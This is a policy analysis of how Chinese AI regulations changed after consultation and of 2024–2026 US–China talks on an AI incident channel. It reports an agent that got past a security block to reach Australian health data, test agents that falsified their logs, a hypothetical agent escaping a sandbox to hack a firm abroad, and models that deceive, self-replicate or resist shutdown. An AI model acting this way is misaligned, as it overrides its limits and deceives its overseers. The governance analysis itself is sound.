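Zhang Xu, a deputy director in the strategic planning department of the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST), said the expert committee's Governance Principles had won consensus through online suggestion boxes, expert reviews and consultation with several parties, according to Technology Times.

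MOST does not appear to have published a full draft or the suggestions it received, so outsiders cannot tell what the suggestions changed. The Beijing AI Principles, led by a member of the committee, had named superintelligence, but a month later the committee wrote about "more advanced AI". An expert reviewer or another ministry may have asked for the vaguer wording, or the committee may have preferred it from the start.

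### The generative AI measures of 2023

CAC published its draft measures on generative AI on April 11, 2023, and took comments until May 10, almost exactly the 30-day minimum. The final text came out in July. *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (Sun and Zeng) compares the two versions closely, and *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Angela Zhang) covers much of the same ground. The table shows the main duties that CAC softened or dropped.

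| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final, July 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research and internal use | Covered, at least on the face of the text | Exempt if the organisation offers no service to the public in China |
| Training data | Providers must ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve its quality |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
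| Illegal output | Providers have three months to adjust the model so that it does not recur | Providers must stop it, remove it and report it, with no three-month deadline |
| Security assessment | Before any public launch | Only for services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people |
| Profiling of users from what they type | Banned | No specific ban |
| Penalties in the measures | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, suspension or termination of the service | Suspension only |

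The changes to the rules on training data and output matter most for a company's daily work. No developer can guarantee that billions of web pages are accurate, or that a language model will never produce a false statement. A single false answer could have counted as a violation under the draft, but the final measures let a company defend itself by showing that it took reasonable steps.

CAC also added new requirements. Providers must sign service agreements with registered users, and inspectors can demand training data and algorithms, where the draft mostly asked for descriptions. The ban on content that undermines "core socialist values" remained and now applies to users as well as providers. Overall, CAC relaxed technical duties that companies could not meet but kept its control over political content.

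The exemption for research is the most important change for frontier safety. In DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, a collection of expert reactions to the draft, Helen Toner of CSET noted that Article 2 applied the measures to research and development, but the remaining articles dealt only with providers of products and services. She wondered whether a later version would add provisions on the earlier stages of development. CAC instead excluded unreleased systems from the measures.

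If an agent used only by its developer's own engineers escaped from a test and broke into another firm's servers, the draft might have given CAC a basis for asking about the agent's training. The final measures would not apply, because the agent was never offered to the public. CAC probably did not have such cases in mind in 2023, and the draft contained no duty to test for them. Still, the exemption removed from the measures' scope the models in which loss of control may first appear. The 2026 ethics review measures fill part of this gap because they cover research.

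Sun and Zeng think several of the changes that softened the text followed criticism from legal experts, from institutes affiliated with authorities such as MIIT, and from companies including Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and Megvii. Some of them had criticised the draft in public. Other ministries probably influenced the text too. CAC issued the draft alone, but six more agencies signed the final measures, including the NDRC, MOST and MIIT, which all have a mandate to promote the industry. Angela Zhang reads the result as a compromise after intense negotiations, in which the officials who favoured development had gained the advantage.

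The timing fits this account. CAC approved the final version internally on May 23, only 13 days after the comment period closed. That left little time to review many comments from the public, but enough to act on a few objections that companies and ministries had already raised.

### A frontier clause that disappeared before the public draft

Comparing public drafts with final texts misses changes made before a draft is published, as happened with the technical standard that supports these measures. An early preparatory document for the standard, which covers basic security requirements, referred to models that deceive people, replicate themselves, write malware or help to make biological or chemical weapons. AI Safety in China (2025) found that the drafters had removed this reference before they published the draft national standard. The final version, released in April 2025, also omitted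 it.

The clause on frontier risks was removed before the public draft was released, so comparing that draft with the final standard shows no change on the subject. Members of the public could have asked for the clause back only if they knew of the earlier document. It is not known who asked for the removal. Companies may have objected to the extra testing, or the drafters may have thought that reliable tests did not yet exist.

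Public comment came too late to protect the clause, but the drafters made detailed changes afterwards. In a companion standard on data annotation, they cut the share of work that must be about safety from 30% to 3%, which saves companies a great deal of work. They also added a minimum of 200 data points for each listed risk, so that none is ignored.

### Ethics review and AI companions

MOST sought public comment on its general ethics review measures in spring 2023, but it is unclear which changes, if any, came from the responses. MIIT published a draft of the AI-specific measures in August 2025 and the final version in April 2026. AI Safety in China considers the two versions largely the same.

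MIIT made the measures stricter by deleting the phrase "where conditions permit" from the draft's requirement that institutions set up ethics committees, and by barring a service centre from doing both reviews of the same project. But it weakened them on misuse, which is one half of frontier safety, by removing misuse and abuse from the risks that applicants must assess. No known revision concerned the other half, models that resist control. There is no public account of who asked for any of these changes.

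MIIT may not have been required to consult the public. A departmental rule normally takes effect 30 days after publication, or on the day of publication in urgent cases. The ethics measures took effect about two weeks before they were made public, so they may formally rank below a departmental rule. If so, MIIT chose to invite comments, which suggests that it saw some use in them.

More changed in the rules on AI companions, which are chatbots that imitate a person and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. The CAC published a draft in December 2025 and issued the final rules with four other agencies on April 10, 2026. The rules have been in force since July 15.

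The final rules apply only to services that offer "continuous emotional interaction", while the draft covered human-like AI in general. They explicitly exclude tutoring bots and office assistants. The agencies also added childcare to the uses they want to encourage.

The change most relevant to human control concerns emergencies, such as a user telling a companion chatbot that he plans to kill himself. The draft required a member of staff to take over the conversation. The final rules require the company to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or an emergency contact, but they let the chatbot continue the conversation. A company with millions of users would need many staff on duty overnight to meet the draft requirement, but could automate much of what the final rules require. The change has little to do with loss of control in the sense of a system resisting its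 operators, but it shows that regulators can drop a requirement for human intervention when it is expensive.

The final rules protect children more strictly than the draft did. The draft had a single mode for minors, while the final rules require several for different ages, with parental consent for users under 14. Companies may not offer minors virtual partners or virtual family members. The agencies also banned content that could lead minors to imitate unsafe behaviour or develop harmful habits. These changes lose companies customers, so industry lobbying is unlikely to explain them. AI Safety in China had expected the agencies to drop duties that would be hard to meet on a large scale. It does not report who pressed for the new protections.

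### No public comment on TC260's framework

There is no sign that TC260 opened any version of its AI Safety Governance Framework to public comment. It issued version 1.0 as a finished text on September 9, 2024. Five days later, CAC asked for public comments on its draft rules for labelling AI-generated content, as Concordia AI reported in its newsletter. Unlike the framework, the labelling rules were going to bind companies.

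The release notice for version 3.0 lists institutions that helped draft it but does not mention a draft for public comment. Consulting chosen institutions probably improved the technical content, since few members of the public could have described how an agent gets around its permissions.

A non-binding text can still go out for comment, as the industry alliance's 2019 Joint Pledge did. That draft included a clause on people taking over a system to avoid loss of control. TC260 also publishes drafts of the standards that grow out of its framework, but by then it has already chosen which risks to list and how to classify them. The public had no formal chance to comment on the framework itself, which has more detail on loss of control than any other Chinese document.

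Taking part in drafting a standard is worth more to a safety organisation than commenting from outside. In spring 2026, Concordia AI announced that TC260 had admitted it to the new working group on AI safety. Concordia AI can now argue, mostly in private, for tests of deception or resistance to shutdown while a standard is still being drafted.

### Draft laws written by academics

Three groups of legal scholars have also circulated such ideas by writing their own draft AI laws, since there is no official draft to comment on. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 said that officials were preparing a draft AI law for the legislature, but the 2025 plan replaced this with "advancing legislative work" on the healthy development of AI.

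Zhou Hui's group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published the first version of its model AI law in August 2023, the second in April 2024 and the third in March 2025. The proposed law would create a dedicated AI regulator and require licences for high-risk uses. The third version adds protection for whistleblowers, including people who report that a company deliberately distorted the results of a security assessment. Companies and government departments would both have to set up channels for such reports.

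Zhang Linghan led the second group, at the China University of Political Science and Law. Its draft is based on levels of risk and includes stronger governance of advanced AI systems and fuller rules on liability, according to Legal 500.

The third group, from Nanjing University, released its "AI Basic Law 1.0" on April 9, 2026. At 13 pages, it is less than half as long as the others, because Chen Kun, the lead author, wants separate laws to supply the details. It would prohibit large-scale unlawful surveillance and limit the state's own use of AI. Its list of high-risk activities includes systems whose capabilities, such as automated decision-making and "social mobilization", could trigger systemic risk. It does not include deception or self-replication among those capabilities.

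The whistleblower clause is probably the most useful of these proposals for frontier safety. If an engineer knew that her company had hidden a test in which a model disabled its own monitoring, she would have somewhere to report it and some protection from being sacked. Current rules depend heavily on what developers choose to disclose, so employees' reports could reveal problems that a review committee would otherwise never hear about.

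The drafts' influence is hard to measure. The academy's third version encouraged third-party ethics reviewers for small companies five months before MIIT proposed its service centres, though MIIT may have had the idea independently. The prospects for a full law have not improved. Zhang Linghan argued in 2025 that the government had turned to smaller, faster rules without abandoning a full law. In April 2026, two articles in state media went further, arguing that conditions for a unified law were "not ripe" and that a systematic one was "not advisable".

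### Whose interests consultation serves

One view is that consultation mainly serves the Party and industry. Balla and colleagues describe it as a safety valve that relieves public pressure and helps preserve the Party's legitimacy. They warn that even the replies they studied could be "window dressing" with no effect on policy. Angela Zhang thinks the generative AI measures offer the Chinese public little protection and instead sent companies and investors a strong signal that the government favoured growth. She also gives the older example of the E-Commerce Law, whose first draft had eight detailed provisions on data protection. Most of them disappeared after intensive lobbying by technology companies.

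The other view is that consultation involves real bargaining. The revisions to the generative AI measures were too specific, and gave up too much of CAC's original plan, to be merely symbolic. Outside AI, a study of the 2008 health care reform cited by Balla and colleagues also found that the government was more likely to change a provision when more comments asked it to.

The AI cases fit the second view better, but the bargaining seems to happen mostly between ministries and companies. That would help explain why loss of control is missing from the revisions. Companies had a strong reason to resist the training data rules, and protecting children has support throughout society. Loss of control has worried experts for years, but no ministry is mainly responsible for it, and few companies would ask for more tests of their own models. Angela Zhang sees a danger in this. She expects the government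 to act decisively once a risk is obvious, but by then it may be too late to reverse the harm.

This explanation is only a guess, because the comments on these AI rules are not public. The ethics measures do not require reviewers to consider whether a model might resist intervention. If nobody asked MIIT to include that requirement, the omission could be an oversight that one good submission would correct. If Shanghai AI Laboratory asked and MIIT refused, the ministry has considered the problem and decided against acting. The final text would be the same in both cases. It is also impossible to tell whether companies objected to safety tests in particular or only to the cost of compliance in general.

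Ministries could settle such questions without publishing every comment. After consulting on river traffic safety in 2019, the Ministry of Transport reported that it had received 221 comments and planned to adopt 53 and reject 167. It also named the main subjects. A similarly short notice from MIIT or CAC, with a sentence of reasons for each major request, would show whether anyone in China is asking for binding rules on loss of control.

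## US–China talks on advanced AI

Foreign governments have little influence over China's AI rules, but the United States has discussed AI risks with China directly since 2024. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. As of early December, there was no public confirmation that the session due in November had taken place or that the channel was working.

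### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. The first session took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024. It covered AI's risks and global governance, according to *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster, CCTV News. The two governments' statements afterwards had little in common. The White House said it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry objected to US restrictions on China's AI industry and wanted the UN to be the main channel for governance.

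Biden and Xi's meeting in Lima that November had a narrower and more definite result. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. CCTV repeated both points in October 2026, so China evidently still stands by them now that the US has a different president.

The nuclear statement is the clearest commitment on AI between the two countries, but it probably required little change from either, since neither had announced a plan to let a machine order a launch. It also covers only the final decision. An AI system that misread radar data could still lead a human to make a terrible choice, and neither country has a way to check how the other uses AI in its command systems.

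### From Beijing to Washington, 2026

CCTV's history of the talks includes nothing between Lima and Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, when he and Xi agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI. Xi and Biden had made a similar agreement two and a half years earlier. Kevin Rudd, the head of Asia Society, told CCTV that the two sides had also reached an understanding in principle that May on a channel for incidents.

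The detailed work happened in trade talks. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Vice Premier He Lifeng's team in the United States on the weekend before the Washington summit and called the meeting "very successful" (CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026). One proposal that weekend was that the two countries alert each other to dangerous AI incidents (TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents*, 2026). On September 24, a commerce ministry spokesman, He Yadong, said the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI under the trade mechanism, as Securities Times reported. The spokesman presumably meant the first within that mechanism, since the Geneva session had taken place more than two years earlier.

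One advantage of putting economic officials in charge is that they meet often and have their leaders' attention. But neither the US Treasury nor China's commerce ministry regulates AI models, and a quarrel over tariffs could hold up work on safety. The arrangement also makes it hard to tell who is responsible in Beijing. On October 8, a Bloomberg reporter asked the foreign ministry when the dialogue would take place and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, suggested asking the department in charge but did not name it, according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site.

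Xi made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts of what they agreed. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI incidents".

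The Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence" (SI). According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese government has kept using its own. The two sides probably mean the same thing, but an official who took "SI incidents" literally could decide that the phrase excludes an accident with an ordinary model.

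The leaders differed more in tone. Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity (ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026)). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although US officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026)).

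On September 28, a foreign reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether China was changing its position, according to Sputnik's Chinese service. The reporter suggested that the new mechanism mostly reflected American thinking because it was limited to safety and warnings. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, did not answer directly. He repeated that the UN should be the main channel and added that China was also willing to talk to the United States, according to Xinhua. China did not have to change its position to accept the mechanism, though it may well have been an American idea. In 2023, China's UN ambassador had called for international mechanisms for risk warning and response, and in July 2026 Xi had asked for risk warning and emergency response systems.

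### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent described what he expected from the next summit. The dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the most specific agenda either government has described in public.

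Six days later, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19.

In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks, and keep AI always under human control. These remarks came last in a passage that also covered Taiwan, trade, drugs and telecoms fraud. Trump presented AI as an opportunity, naming super intelligence as an area for cooperation alongside farm products and energy. The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The account does not mention the incident channel, the dialogue session or military AI.

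The next day Bessent claimed a larger result, telling CNBC the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. If he is right, the agreement extends the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to war in general. China has argued since 2021 that weapon systems should stay under human control, so Xi may well have agreed. But the Chinese account does not confirm it, and "any military decisions" covers far more than "major" operations. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) may describe the same understanding, but neither Xinhua's account nor the Reuters report mentions "minimum guardrails".

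Having a human involved may not be enough either. CCTV, citing CNN, described a case in which American forces were preparing to board a merchant ship because of an intelligence report that it carried nuclear material. An officer checked again and found that an analyst had written the report with a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

### Whether the November session took place

Neither government appears to have announced a separate dialogue session in November. Officials may have counted the summit as the session. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) had described a "new Shenzhen dialogue" on super intelligence. Bessent and He Lifeng, whose teams had held the September talks, were both in Shenzhen, so they could easily have met there without publicity.

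However, in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a November 24 opinion article in the Chinese magazine Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) still described the session as set for November and reported no result. The leaders discussed AI that month, but if officials also held a working session, they have not published an agenda or a result.

The missing November session matters because officials had put off the details until then. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to CCTV, cites people involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side as saying that time was very short in September, so the two countries planned to discuss specific issues in November.

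The little additional evidence about the channel is conflicting. In CCTV's October 5 report, Rudd said he understood that the channel was already operating. Five weeks later, Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish. On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Rudd may have heard of an informal arrangement, such as a few officials who know whom to call. There is no public report that anyone has used the channel.

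Chris Lehane of OpenAI told CCTV that the company had discussed a "red telephone" for AI. The original was the Moscow–Washington hotline, an encrypted telegraph link. The Soviet Union and the United States signed a memorandum on it in June 1963 and had it working in August. About the same amount of time has now passed for the AI channel, but no published document explains how it works.

### An agent that breaks into a company abroad

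Suppose a developer in Beijing is testing how well an AI agent finds security flaws. Because of a mistake in the settings, the agent reaches the internet on a Saturday night, breaks into a payroll company in Ohio and copies its customer database. The developer's engineers notice on Monday.

The Chinese documents would have called for the developer to prevent this. TC260's voluntary framework recommends sandboxes and live monitoring, and if the project was under ethics review, its leader would have to report the change in risk. But no Chinese text discussed so far recommends or requires that the developer warn the victim or a foreign government.

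The September agreement should fill that gap between the governments. As Bessent describes it, each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models, so China would be expected to call the United States. Neither government has described the route a warning would take, so what follows is a guess. The developer might tell CAC or the national computer emergency response centre, which would have to find whoever runs the channel. If that is He Lifeng's trade team, it would call the US Treasury, which would tell the FBI, which would contact the company in Ohio.

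The Americans might well call first. The payroll company would probably notice the break-in on Sunday and report it to the FBI, whose investigators would see an attack from a Chinese server and suspect Chinese spies. If the United States then used the channel, the official in Beijing might know nothing about the break-in, because the developer had not yet noticed it, and an honest denial would look like a lie.

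A prompt Chinese warning would be much better, but the Americans would have reason to doubt it, since China could also use "our agent did it by itself" as an excuse for spying. To be believed, China would need to share the agent's logs and explain how it got out. The developer would not want to reveal its methods, and the logs might be wrong, since agents in some Chinese tests have falsified theirs. The FBI would also want proof that nobody had kept the data and that no copy of the agent was still running.

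The reverse case is no easier. If an American AI agent broke into a company in Hangzhou, the White House's announcement would not require the agent's developer to tell the US government. China's Ministry of State Security would probably take an interest, since its minister already regards American models as a threat.

A similar incident has already happened between allies. In June 2026, according to CCTV, an OpenAI agent was collecting Australian medical data when a security measure blocked it. The agent found a way into a data portal of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI apologised publicly on September 28. In the same situation, China would have had much more reason than Australia to suspect an American attack.

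Yuyuan Tantian lists most of what is missing from the channel. The two governments would need to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if one of them stays silent. The commentary names models that get out of control or escape (模型失控、逃逸) as cases both sides should know about at once. It also warns that the mechanism cannot remain a verbal promise.

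Both countries would also have to make developers report escapes to their own governments, because a government cannot pass on a warning it has not received. They should also agree that a warning is not an admission of guilt. Otherwise officials and company lawyers would have a strong reason to delay a warning until they knew everything, which could take weeks.

### What the Chinese documents support

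The table sorts possible subjects for the talks by how much support they have in Chinese official texts.

| Subject | Support | Chinese position | American position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notification of incidents | Strong | Asked for risk warning mechanisms in 2023; agreed to a channel in 2026 | Agreed to the same channel |
| Safety of AI agents | Strong | Longest appendix in TC260's framework; joint opinions from three agencies | Wants to exchange testing methods for advanced models in general |
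| Misuse by non-state groups | Strong | Warnings about terrorists at the UN and in TC260's framework | Wants to guard against shared risks, but also blames Chinese models for cyberattacks |
| Human control of nuclear decisions | Strong | Affirmed in Lima and repeated by state media in 2026 | Affirmed in Lima; Bessent now claims a wider military agreement |
| Shared tests | Partial | The 2025 Action Plan proposes mutual recognition of results, with no agency in charge | Exchange of best practices for testing before release |
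| Red lines | Partial | Scientists and Shanghai AI Laboratory propose them; TC260 wants to study shared norms | Trump is reluctant to add guardrails |
| Slower development | Opposed | Rejected in September 2026 | Wants to keep its lead |
| Limits on capability | None | No official text sets a ceiling | No public proposal in the talks |
| Intrusive verification | None | No official text offers inspections | Rejects centralised control by international bodies |

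Cyberattacks are the best example of a subject that has strong support in the texts but is still difficult. TC260 and Bessent both worry about attacks that use AI, but each government also suspects the other. A narrower agreement on criminals and terrorists would avoid most of this problem. If a gang used an open-weight Chinese model to attack hospitals in both countries, neither government would have a reason to protect it. The two governments could begin by exchanging examples of malicious prompts and the methods criminals use to remove a model's safeguards.

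AI agents are also a promising topic for talks, because Chinese regulators have written so much about them. American officials could ask what Chinese developers do when an agent avoids interruption, a concern China has itself raised. Including CAC or TC260 would help, since their staff know the subject better than trade negotiators do.

The two governments mean different things by shared tests. Bessent wants to exchange methods, while the Action Plan also calls for countries to accept each other's results. Neither proposal would let foreign testers examine an unreleased model. Even exchanging methods is risky for tests of dangerous capabilities, because a good test of hacking skill reveals which attacks its designers know about. Tests of whether an agent accepts shutdown are a safer place to start, because they reveal much less about weapons and both countries would benefit from better ones.

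A more modest proposal may bring red lines closer. Yuyuan Tantian wants the two countries to agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviours count as serious loss of control, definitions they need for the incident channel anyway. Once both governments agree that, for example, a model copying itself to an outside server is serious, it would be easier to ask developers to prevent it. But China's support for doing so is untested, and the commentary is not an official position.

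Abiri argues that the talks should go beyond a channel for reporting incidents, which helps only after something has gone wrong, and next address what developers must do before they release a powerful system. He thinks an idea that is already US policy is an obstacle to this. China's texts partly support his proposal, since its ethics review can begin before training, but their requirements on loss of control are too weak to serve as a model.

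### China's refusal to slow down

Opposition is clearest on slowing AI development. China's rejection of the pacing proposal from Anthropic's Dario Amodei in September 2026 was predictable from the Chinese documents, which have put development first since the 2017 plan.

The proposal was probably even less attractive because it came from Amodei, who runs one of the leading American developers. A slowdown that left everyone's relative position unchanged would preserve the American lead. Chinese officials also believe that the United States is already deliberately slowing their country down through export controls, so the proposal could easily look to them like a request to accept voluntarily what the United States was trying to impose.

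China might still accept a rule against one dangerous practice, such as the unsupervised self-improvement that worries Xue Lan. Such a rule would leave companies free to compete in other ways, and might be easier for China to accept than a general slowdown. But so far only experts have called for such limits, and no ministry has adopted them.

The American government is not asking for a slowdown either, and each government can point to the other as a reason to hurry. In September, Trump explained his reluctance to add guardrails by saying he wanted to preserve US leadership. After Shenzhen, Bessent argued that keeping the lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

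### How far the texts predict what China will do

American analysts disagree about how much weight to give the Chinese documents. In its July 2026 collection of statements by Xi, diplomats and scientists, MIRI finds a consistent concern about losing control of AI. On this view, China is a possible partner, and the United States should test how far it would cooperate.

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank, is more doubtful in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (September 2026). It points out that experts on frontier risks have a weaker position than the security and industrial agencies. It also cites that month's essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who began his appeal for AI risk controls with political security, which in China means above all the security of Communist Party rule.

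Both organisations have a stake in the answer. MIRI wants an international halt to work on superintelligence, which would be nearly impossible without China. SCSP exists to strengthen the United States in its technological competition with China.

SCSP's point about institutions is the stronger of its two. CnAISDA has no regulatory power, and the list of research that needs outside ethics review is controlled by MIIT and MOST, which mainly promote technology and industry. Chen's essay is weaker evidence, because political security comes first in China's official doctrine of national security, and a minister of state security would probably begin there whatever the subject. The essay does show that a powerful ministry sees AI largely as a contest with foreign enemies, and that ministry might have a say in what China reveals through an incident channel.

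The talks offer a rough test of how well the texts predict China's positions. Someone who had read them in July 2026 would have expected China to accept incident warnings, insist on the UN, and refuse to slow down, and it did all three within about two months. Xi also used exactly the same Chinese words about keeping AI "always under human control" in Shanghai in July and, according to Xinhua, with Trump in November. The texts therefore seem to be a good guide to what Chinese leaders will say and agree to, although three correct predictions are a small sample and look easier in hindsight.

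The texts are a much poorer guide to what happens after an agreement. Biden and Xi agreed in 2023 to hold government talks, but only one session is known to have taken place, though the United States may be as responsible for that as China. There is no sign that the two countries have begun any of the mutually recognised tests in the Action Plan. An American official could reasonably rely on the texts when choosing what to propose, but would need other evidence that Chinese companies and ministries were carrying out what was agreed.

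The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes Xi urging safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs. The administration has promised no new duties for developers as part of the talks. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that federal cooperation with China might be slow and that California could go first, building trust and a framework for others to copy. The state could exchange safety standards with Chinese experts, but it could not respond to a warning about a military system or speak for the US government in a crisis.

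Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If they want the channel to work, they could publish the names of the offices that answer it and run a drill with an invented incident. Neither step would require the countries to trust each other's intentions or slow down their companies.
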